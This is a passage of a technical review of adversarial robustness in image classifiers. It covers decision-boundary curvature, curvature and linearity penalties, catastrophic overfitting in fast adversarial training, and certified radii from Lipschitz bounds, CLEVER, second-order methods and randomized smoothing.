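These tests used DeepFool, whose perturbations stop just past the boundary. Detection on GoogLeNet became less accurate when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times as long, because a local estimate of curvature is less relevant to a boundary farther away. They suggested combining the method with detectors that work better on larger perturbations. They didn't test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and looks for a perturbation that also keeps the curvature estimate low. The results are therefore better evidence for the asymmetry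 of the boundary than for the detector as a defence.

### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues studied the boundary in many directions. For each image, their search looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label while keeping all pixel values valid, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 such directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

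They compared two ResNet-50 networks and two larger WideResNet-70 networks. In each pair, one network was trained normally and the other adversarially, with perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The table shows, for the ResNet-50 pair, how many of the 100 images change label under perturbations up to a given length, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
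|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was within 0.25 of 89 images even in the tenth direction. If the boundary were flat and 0.1 away, a perturbation in a random direction would typically need a length of about 5.5 to reach it. The perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, compared with about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

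The search found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image. If the boundaries were flat, the search exact and pixel values unlimited, it would have found at most nine, one for each rival class. So the boundaries bend, or the search missed the exact perpendiculars and left parts of them for later directions to use, or both. The search could have missed them because it is approximate and because the limits on pixel values can rule out the exact perpendicular.

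Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between the 50 main directions, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions, which contradicts the early idea that they are isolated points. However, their averages exclude boundary points with invalid pixel values, which made up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded points are probably farther away than the rest, which would make the true average distance larger than reported.

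The group measured curvature for 50 of the images, using ten directions per image and networks with smooth ELU units. They found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point. The ordinary network tended towards negative mean curvature near images, as in the 2017 study. The boundary curved much more within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones, which supports Moosavi Dezfooli's conclusion that the boundary bends strongly in only a small set of directions. This difference also helps explain why the random subspaces tested in 2016 showed so little evidence of curvature.

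Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images. The difference was smaller in random subspaces, where even the ordinary network's boundary had little curvature. Training method affected both distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy did.

Part of this flattening may come from scale, since enlarging the geometry around an image lowers every curvature without changing any shape. Based on the table, adversarial training seems to have increased the typical stability radius by a factor of five to ten. The product of curvature and radius would show whether the boundary also changed shape, but Paiton and colleagues don't report it.

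Paiton and colleagues correct an error in two earlier methods of exploring many directions around an image. Those methods build perpendicular vectors and then clip the resulting pixel values to the valid range, which changes the vectors' directions. Paiton and colleagues checked this on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of vectors that was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

The study is small for such general conclusions. The CIFAR-10 results come from one training run per network, and the curvature analysis of the WideResNets covers only ten images and eight directions. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images, probably because many pixels are at the limits of their range. The group did not test ImageNet networks, and every distance is an upper bound.

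### Penalizing curvature

Paiton and colleagues compared networks that were already trained, and such a comparison can't show whether low curvature causes robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had approached this question in 2018 by reducing curvature directly. They first trained an existing ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input shrank sharply.

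The extra training also narrowed the gap in accuracy between one-step and multi-step attacks. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the original network was 38.0% accurate under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 0.2% accurate under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient points to a nearly worst-case perturbation, so further steps gain little.

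Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), tries to produce the same geometry without training on adversarial examples. For an image x with loss ℓ, each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(x), and let z be the vector of its signs, scaled to length 1.
2. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
3. Add the penalty γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss, where γ sets its weight.
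4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

For a small h, the difference between the two gradients is about hHz, where H is the Hessian, so the penalty is large when the loss curves strongly along z. A finite h makes the method usable with ReLU networks.

The choice of z matters because only a few eigenvalues of H are large. If H had only one nonzero eigenvalue, λ, then ‖Hz‖² would average λ²/3,072 for a random unit vector z in 3,072 dimensions. The gradient of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an average cosine of 0.43 with the most curved direction, so choosing z along the gradient would give about 0.18λ², or 570 times as much. The sign of the gradient works almost as well and suits attacks that limit the change per pixel.

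The group applied CURE to trained networks for 20 epochs. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
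| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the benefit of adversarial training, and its penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. On SVHN too, networks trained with CURE were somewhat less robust than adversarially trained ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that effects beyond second order, or a poor choice of h and γ, may explain the gap.

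### Penalizing departures from linearity

CURE tests the loss in one direction. Qin and co-workers, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), instead search the whole ball of allowed perturbations for the point where the loss departs most from its tangent at the image. Let γ now stand for the size of this largest departure. Every allowed perturbation δ then satisfies

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

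The loss near an image can only become large if the loss at the image, the slope or the departure from linearity is large. For example, if these three terms are at most 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss never exceeds 0.6. With two classes and logarithmic loss, the classification changes only when the loss reaches ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so it would not change here.

Local linearity regularization trains the network to reduce all three terms and evaluates the slope term at the point the search finds. The search uses gradient descent and may miss the largest departure, so the inequality doesn't give a guarantee in practice. Qin and co-workers found that this search needs far fewer steps than the attack in ordinary adversarial training.

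### Whether the penalties only hide gradients

In gradient masking, a defence seems to work because its gradients give an attacker no useful direction, even though small adversarial perturbations still exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for it in the Wide ResNet trained with CURE. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses scores instead of gradients was weaker and left accuracy at 44.5%.

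*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provided a more independent test by introducing AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every defence. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. Of the 49 models without random components, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below their published robustness, and a few fell to zero. The models with low curvature held up much better, as the table shows for CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255.

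| Training | Clean accuracy | Published accuracy under attack | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| CURE, Wide ResNet | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and co-workers) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Local linearity regularization | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The two CURE models lost slightly less accuracy than the adversarially trained one. Random search alone left the CURE Wide ResNet at 47.7%, so it was weaker than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative. For one defence that AutoAttack broke, random search reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient attack reduced it only to 32.3%. Gradient masking therefore doesn't explain CURE's results. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because Croce and Hein mostly tested models that other groups had each trained under their own conditions.

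### The sudden failure of one-step adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training is slow because it runs a multi-step attack at every update. Training on FGSM examples needs only one attack step, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs. Accuracy under FGSM rises at the same time, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images.

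*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used AutoAttack to measure the effect of catastrophic overfitting on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. FGSM training gave 61.6% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was 0.00%, although the network still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly.

When the loss surface is curved, a network can classify the endpoint of an FGSM attack correctly but misclassify points along the way. Suppose the score gap along the attack path is F(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t), where t = 1 is the full allowed change and a positive gap means a correct answer. The gap is 1 at both ends, so the training example looks safe, but the answer changes at t ≈ 0.21 and the gap falls to −0.5 at the halfway point. If the gap were linear, it would stay positive along the whole path whenever it was positive at both ends. Because it is curved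 here, training only on the endpoint does not penalize the error in between.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that FGSM attacks of 2/255 sharply lowered the accuracy of a failed network that had trained with changes of 8/255, while attacks of 6/255 did little harm. They also tracked the cosine between the loss gradients at the start and end of the attack step, which stays near 1 if the loss is nearly linear. In one run the cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

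Keeping the loss nearly linear can prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) introduced GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned. GradAlign prevented the overfitting but lengthened training, because each update has to differentiate through a gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found that adding noise to the images also prevents the overfitting, and attributed this to better local linearity rather than to more varied training images.

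Teymourian and colleagues propose SORA, which uses curvature to adjust the attack instead of penalizing curvature. It estimates what share v of the slope remains after an attack step, then sets the next maximum step size to 0.02/(1 − v), up to twice the allowed change per pixel. The step gets shorter as the loss bends more, so the attack is less likely to jump over a region of errors. The researchers compared SORA with other one-step methods under AutoAttack at 8/255, on PathMNIST medical images and on 100 ImageNet classes.

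| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, attacked | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM (stronger random noise) | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER (penalty on abnormal examples) | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

ELLE, a newer penalty on departures from local linearity, also remained robust on the medical images, but needed substantially more computation or memory. By 2026, then, such penalties could still prevent the failure under strong attacks, but less demanding methods could match them. The comparison kept each method's settings the same on every dataset, which suits SORA because it was designed to need no tuning. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the other methods, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss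 elsewhere.

### Whether low curvature is the cause or a by-product

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that low curvature is the main reason adversarial training works, since CURE produces similar robustness by targeting curvature alone. The experiment shows that a curvature penalty can create robustness, but not that adversarial training works in the same way, because two methods can reach similar results through different mechanisms.

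CURE may change more than the curvature. The quadratic formula for the radius also depends on the slope and on how far the loss is from the level at which the answer changes, and training with the penalty can alter both. The published measurements track curvature and accuracy during training, but not these two quantities. Shrinking all the scores would also reduce the penalty, but that alone can't explain the result because it would leave every answer unchanged, including those on attacked images.

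The evidence from one-step training is also mixed. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) found that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting in a simple network but isn't necessary. The early warning in the SORA experiment doesn't show that curvature causes the failure either, since whatever does cause it could bend the loss surface first.

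Two papers from 2026 propose such causes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* argues that FGSM explores too few directions, so the network learns to respond to FGSM's perturbations as it would to a trigger, a planted pattern that prompts a particular answer. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* attributes the failure to a drift in the network's weights that doesn't show up in the training loss. The backdoor paper has some evidence on the role of weights. Directly limiting their size reduced the problem, but training remained unstable and the failure could return at any time.

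## Radii that can be guaranteed

A better search might still find an adversarial example where AutoAttack fails. A certificate rules this out within a stated radius by proving that the classifier's answer stays the same everywhere inside it. That radius is a lower bound on the stability radius of one input, whereas the earlier results gave upper limits for whole families of classifiers. The lower bound can be far smaller than the true stability radius. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites a comparison in which the gap between lower and upper bounds reached five orders of magnitude.

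Most certificates rely on a limit on how fast the score gap can fall. If the gap is 6 and can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 2 changes the answer. The limit of 3 is a Lipschitz constant of the gap, and a value that is both correct and small is hard to find.

### Multiplying the slopes of the layers

In 2013, Szegedy and co-workers proposed the simplest method, which is to bound how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiply the bounds. If the first layer at most doubles the distance and the second at most triples it, the two together multiply it by at most 6. For a layer with weight matrix W and the ℓ2 norm, the largest possible stretch is the operator norm ‖W‖, the matrix's largest singular value. ReLUs, sigmoids and softplus units (a smoothed ReLU) don't increase the distance, because their slopes never exceed 1. The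 product of the operator norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

For a network with one hidden layer, f_j(x) = w_j·σ(Ux), where σ is the activation function, this gives

Δ(x) ≥ min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖U‖).

The bound takes little compute, since the denominator is the same for every image, but it is usually very loose. One reason is that a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, yet the product of their norms is 100, so the guaranteed radius is 100 times too small. These errors multiply across layers, so overstating the effect of each of ten layers by a factor of 2 makes the final limit 1,024 times too high.

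The other main reason is that a single constant has to bound the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, which then applies even to images far from them. In the ellipse example used for DeepFool, f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, the slope grows without limit away from the origin, so no finite global constant exists and no radius can be guaranteed this way.

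### The steepest slope near the input

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem of 2017 uses only the slopes inside a ball around the input. Write F_j = f_c − f_j for the gap between the chosen class and class j, and let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇F_j(y)‖_q at any point y within ℓp distance R of x. No perturbation shorter than

α = max over R > 0 of min{ min over j ≠ c of F_j(x)/L_j(R), R }

changes the answer.

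To prove it, fix R and suppose that a perturbation δ no longer than R lets class j draw level with class c. The gap F_j has then fallen to zero or below on the straight line from x to x + δ. The total fall is the sum of the slopes along this line:

F_j(x) ≤ −∫₀¹ ∇F_j(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Hölder's inequality bounds the right-hand side above by L_j(R)‖δ‖_p, so ‖δ‖_p must be at least F_j(x)/L_j(R). The argument covers only the ball of radius R, so the guarantee can't exceed R. Since the argument works for every R, one can choose the R that gives the largest guarantee.

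The guarantee cannot exceed the ball's radius R, but a larger ball includes steeper slopes, which lower the guarantee. At the point (2, 1) in the ellipse example, the gap is 4. With R = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.1. With R = 1, the steepest slope in the ball is 16.5, so the guarantee is 4/16.5 ≈ 0.24. The best choice, R ≈ 0.35, guarantees a radius of about 0.35, compared with the true radius of 0.558.

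For a linear classifier the bound is exact. The gradient of F_j is w_c − w_j everywhere, so L_j(R) doesn't depend on R, and R can be arbitrarily large. The bound then reduces to the smallest value of F_j(x)/‖w_c − w_j‖_q over j, which is the formula for the radius of a multiclass linear classifier.

For a network, L_j(R) is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko found an upper bound for one hidden layer of softplus units. If unit r has weight vector u_r, a perturbation of ℓ2 length R changes the unit's input by at most R‖u_r‖, so the unit's slope must lie between two known values. The squared length of ∇F_j is a sum over pairs of hidden units, and the bound uses the extreme slopes that make each term largest. This still overestimates the slope of F_j, because no single input need produce all these extremes at once. With more layers, the calculation has to treat almost every path through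 the network separately, and the amount of computation rises steeply.

### Tests on shallow and deep networks

Hein and Andriushchenko computed both kinds of guarantee for networks with 1,024 hidden units. The table shows the global guarantee as a fraction of the local one, averaged over test images. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
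|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was better in every case, by a factor of up to about 8. The gain for an ordinary MNIST network was modest, but the networks tested have only one hidden layer, and the product's errors compound with depth.

The cross-Lipschitz penalty in the last row comes from the theorem, which gives a large radius when the score gap is large and its slope is small. The usual training loss already favors a large gap. The penalty favors a small slope by adding to that loss the average of ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖² over all training images x_i and all pairs of classes l and m. It measures slopes only at the training images, so a low value does not guarantee that slopes are small throughout the balls around them.

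On MNIST, the penalty increased both the guaranteed radii and the size of successful perturbations, with similar or better test error. For one handwritten 1, an attack needed a perturbation of length 1.2 against the network trained with weight decay, 1.1 against the one trained with dropout and 2.6 against the one trained with the penalty. The first two altered images still clearly showed a 1, while the third looked like a cross between a 1 and an 8. On CIFAR-10, when training included shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the penalty did well on test error and perturbation size, but the guarantees were not significantly better. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that the shallow network was too poor a classifier of these photographs. On German traffic signs, the network trained with dropout was clearly more accurate than the one trained with the penalty and about as hard to attack.

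They also applied the penalty to a residual network with 32 layers. Successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 became two to three times as long as with weight decay or dropout, but the network made slightly more test errors and took ten times as long to train. For this network they had only upper bounds on the radius of stability. The attack used a linear approximation of the classifier, so part of the increase may have occurred because the approximation worked less well on the network trained with the penalty.

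Upper and lower bounds can also respond differently to training. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, adversarial training improved both bounds on MNIST and slightly improved them on CIFAR-10. But *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that it often increased the upper bounds considerably, while the lower bounds almost never improved and often got worse. The networks' true radii may still have grown, since a lower bound also depends on how well the proof method suits the network. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a weakness of adversarial training that could contribute. Training lowers the loss at the perturbations an attack finds, so it can favour networks on which the attack works badly over networks that are actually robust. That paper instead trains networks with one hidden layer to minimise a proven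 upper limit on the worst-case loss under ℓ∞ perturbations.

The 2018 paper on linear regions used a training penalty designed to raise its lower bounds on the radius. On Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks trained with this penalty had an average guaranteed radius larger than the average perturbation that fooled ordinarily trained ones, so a weak attack cannot explain the improvement.

### Bounds for deeper networks

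Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017), in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived bounds for convolutional networks by working backwards from the output. They start with the change in output needed to alter the answer and calculate the smallest change to the last layer's input that could cause it. They then treat that as the change required in the previous layer's output, and repeat the calculation back to the image. Their formulas cover fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They checked the bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no perturbation that violated them.

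However, the bounds were very small. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, noted that the perturbations found by the fast gradient sign method were several orders of magnitude larger. The reviewer suggested that the bounds might be loose or the attack weak, and recommended a test with DeepFool. But in earlier tests on these two datasets, DeepFool's perturbations were only about 3.5 to 5 times shorter than those of the fast gradient sign method, so a better attack would probably have closed little of the gap. Most of it must come from the bounds, where the slack from each layer multiplies.

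Local limits on the slope later became available for large networks as well. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives them for max-pooling and for linear layers followed by ReLUs, the building blocks of AlexNet and the VGG networks. The guaranteed radii were orders of magnitude larger than those from the global constant, though they may still be too small to matter. The increase agrees with Hein and Andriushchenko's expectation that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks.

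### Estimating the slope by sampling

A different response to the difficulty of finding L_j(R) is to estimate it. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes at the creases. They then proposed the CLEVER score, which replaces the steepest slope with a statistical estimate:

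1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, and compute the length of the score gap's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is the extreme-value distribution for quantities that have an upper limit.
5. Take the fitted upper limit as the steepest slope, and divide the score gap by it. The score is the result or 5, whichever is smaller.

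The method needs only gradients, so it works on ImageNet networks for which no useful guarantee existed. The next table compares the average score with the average ℓ2 length of perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, a strong optimization method. Both averages are for changing the network's answer to the runner-up class.

| Network and data | Successful perturbation | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
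| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.14 |

A true lower bound cannot exceed the size of a successful perturbation on any image, so its average cannot exceed the average perturbation. The average score did exceed it for both fully connected networks, by more than a factor of two on CIFAR-10. The score was also too large for some images on networks where the average was not. With a randomly chosen target class, it exceeded the successful perturbation for 23% of the images on Inception-v3 and 2% on the other two ImageNet networks, though Weng and colleagues noted that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small. For attacks that could aim at any class,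 the average score stayed below the average perturbation on all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested.

They also found that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images. This confirms that the distribution describes the sampled maxima, but not that the samples include the steepest slopes. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in a ball of radius 5 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷ of lying within 4.9 of the centre. Almost all the samples for a CIFAR-10 image therefore lie about 5 away from it, whereas the attack crossed the boundary at about 0.2. If the gap falls most steeply close to the image, the samples miss the steepest slopes.

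Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that gradient masking, which makes attacks overestimate the radius, also makes the CLEVER score too large. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel value, its class scores are staircase functions with zero slope almost everywhere. The gap between them therefore appears never to fall when measured at random samples, and the CLEVER score takes its maximum of 5 however close the boundary is.

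*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a follow-up by the score's developers, answers the argument about masking. They compute the score from the network's raw outputs, before the softmax or sigmoid that can flatten gradients. They also sample many points around the image, so some are likely to lie outside a region of masked gradients. They concede that layers without a usable derivative, such as rounding, need separate treatment. These measures make a badly misleading score less likely, but sampling cannot rule one out, so the objection that CLEVER gives no guarantee stands. The score is still useful for roughly comparing networks, and a score far below the size of the smallest known adversarial perturbation may indicate that a better attack exists.

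### Certificates from second derivatives

The 2017 theorem allows for the gap falling at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary. A bound on the second derivatives rules this out because it limits how quickly the slope can change. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses such a bound to certify a radius in the ℓ2 norm.

Let F be the gap between the chosen class and one rival, and suppose that every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between −K and K everywhere. The stability radius against this rival is the distance from x to the nearest point y with F(y) = 0. Finding that point is a non-convex problem, so the method replaces the condition F(y) = 0 with a price η on the gap:

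D(η) = min over y of ½‖y − x‖² + ηF(y).

At the nearest boundary point, F is zero and the expression equals ½Δ². Its minimum over all y, D(η), can't be larger, so Δ ≥ √(2D(η)) for every η. The term ½‖y − x‖² has second derivative 1 in every direction, and the second derivative of ηF is at least −ηK when η is positive. The sum is therefore convex for positive η up to 1/K, so gradient descent can compute D(η) reliably. The method tries different values of η in this range. If the lowest point for some η lies on the boundary, it is the nearest boundary point, and the certificate equals the true radius.

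This happens in the ellipse example. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 8, so K = 8 and η can go up to 0.125. At η ≈ 0.1006, the lowest point is (1.665, 0.554), which is on the ellipse, and the certificate equals the exact radius, 0.558. The earlier quadratic formula with the same K guarantees only 0.38 because, apart from K, it uses only the score's value and slope at the starting point.

A loose K reduces the radius that can be certified. With K = 20 in the same example, η cannot exceed 0.05, which is too small for the lowest point to reach the ellipse, and the proven radius is 0.50. Singla and Feizi's certificate would be only 0.34, because they use the distance from x to the lowest point instead of √(2D(η)). The two are equal when that point is on the boundary. Otherwise the distance is a valid guarantee but smaller than necessary.

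To find K for a network with one hidden layer, they write out the Hessian of the gap:

H = Uᵀ diag((w_c − w_j) ⊙ σ″(Ux)) U,

where ⊙ multiplies the entries of two vectors in pairs. Only σ″, the second derivative of the activation function, depends on the input. For softplus it lies between 0 and ¼, so K is at most ¼‖U‖² times the largest entry of |w_c − w_j|. If ‖U‖ = 2 and the largest entry is 1, then K = 1. In deeper networks, each hidden layer adds a term of its own. The term contains the square of the product of the operator norms up to that layer, so the looseness of Szegedy's product returns in a more severe form. If the product overstates the slope eightfold, the corresponding term in K is 64 times too large.

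The method needs activation functions whose first and second derivatives have known bounds, such as sigmoid, tanh and softplus. This requirement excludes ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead construct a quadratic function that provably stays below the score gap.

K depends only on the weights, so training can penalize it directly. This penalty limits curvature over the whole input space, while CURE penalizes an estimate of curvature near each training image. For sigmoid networks trained on MNIST without the penalty, the method could guarantee a radius of 0.5 for 54% of images with two layers (one hidden layer and the output layer) and for none with three or four. With the penalty, it could do so for 84%, 88% and 90% of images with two, three and four layers respectively, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage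 point. Training on perturbations found by a similar convex method raised these percentages to between 93% and 96%.

The next table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58 for softplus networks trained with both the penalty and these perturbations. For comparison, it also gives the best result from two earlier methods, COAP and CROWN-IBP, for the same number of layers. Both methods bound the values that each unit can take.

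| Layers | MNIST, curvature | MNIST, earlier methods | Fashion-MNIST, curvature | Fashion-MNIST, earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.8% | 45.0% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 44.7% | 49.6% | 48.1% |

The advantage shrinks with depth, as expected, because K becomes looser. The certificate also depends heavily on training with the curvature penalty. On an ordinary three-layer sigmoid network, its average guaranteed radius was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for CROWN, a certificate based on slopes. With the penalty, its average was 1.08, compared with 0.40 for CROWN. The method can also show that a guaranteed radius is exact, which few other methods can do. For networks trained with somewhat stronger penalties, it found the provably nearest boundary point for 44% of MNIST test images with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four.

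Unless they stated otherwise, Singla and Feizi computed each image's certificate only against the runner-up class. The nearest boundary may belong to a class with a lower score, so a complete guarantee requires the smallest certificate over all nine other classes. The certified accuracies in the table could be lower under that rule. The networks were also small and fully connected, and the main comparison left out CIFAR-10 because such networks classify it poorly.

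### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Instead of measuring a finished network's slope, one can build a network that can't be steep. If every layer has an operator norm of at most 1, the product of the norms is at most 1 too, and no perturbation of length r moves the vector of scores by more than r. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·r, which gives

Δ(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / √2,

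where j is the runner-up. A gap of 1 guarantees a radius of 0.71. The certificate requires no search or sampling, and it covers all rivals at once because the runner-up has the smallest gap. Under a fixed slope limit, a network also can't increase its score gap just by scaling up its weights, so a larger gap always means a larger guaranteed radius.

For two classes, the slope limit doesn't exclude any decision boundary in principle, although Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global constants seems to apply here because a good classifier may need sharp transitions between classes. The score gap at each input can be defined as its distance to the boundary, positive on the first class's side and negative on the other. This function never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, gives the same answers as the original classifier, and equals the stability radius at every input of the first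 class. The practical difficulty is that the constrained layers must be able to approximate such a function, and training must find it.

A softer version includes the norms in the training objective instead of constraining them directly. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this as Lipschitz-margin training. The method computes a guaranteed radius for each training image from the score gap and an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, then trains the network so that this radius exceeds a chosen value for as many images as possible. According to the survey, the method enlarged the provable radii of large networks and made the networks more robust to attacks adapted to the defence.

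### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids having to analyse the network's layers. It turns a base classifier into a new one, whose answer at x is the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate is added to x. Cohen and co-workers published a tight guarantee for this smoothed classifier in 2019. If the base classifier gives class A with probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B < p_A, the smoothed classifier's ℓ2 radius satisfies

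Δ(x) ≥ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

In the proof for two classes, shifting the input x by δ shifts the centre of the noise by the same amount. Among all base classifiers that give class A with probability p_A before the shift, the one whose probability drops most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, so the probability of class A stays above one half until the shift reaches that length. The same radius therefore holds for every other base classifier with the same p_A. The bound is exact for a linear classifier, as Hein and Andriushchenko's is.

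In practice p_A is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. These samples give a valid lower limit on p_A whatever the shape of the network, whereas CLEVER's samples cannot limit how steep an unseen region might be. The guarantee holds except for a small, chosen chance of error. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same answer, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a radius of 1.5σ. If all of 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises only to 3.2σ. Singla and Feizi name the computation this sampling requires at prediction time as the method's main drawback.

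The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier's own radius may be tiny. The base classifier must recognize very noisy images. For a colour photograph with 3,072 values and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, or 24 times the guaranteed radius in the example above. Yet if the boundary is flat and 1.16 away, only 1% of such noise vectors change the answer, which is another instance of the gap between random and worst-case noise. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the detail that the classifier needs.

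Singla and Feizi proved that smoothing also limits curvature. A direct calculation shows that averaging over the noise keeps the second derivative of each class probability, along any straight line, below 0.48/σ². With σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.9, regardless of the base network's depth or how sharply its own boundary bends.

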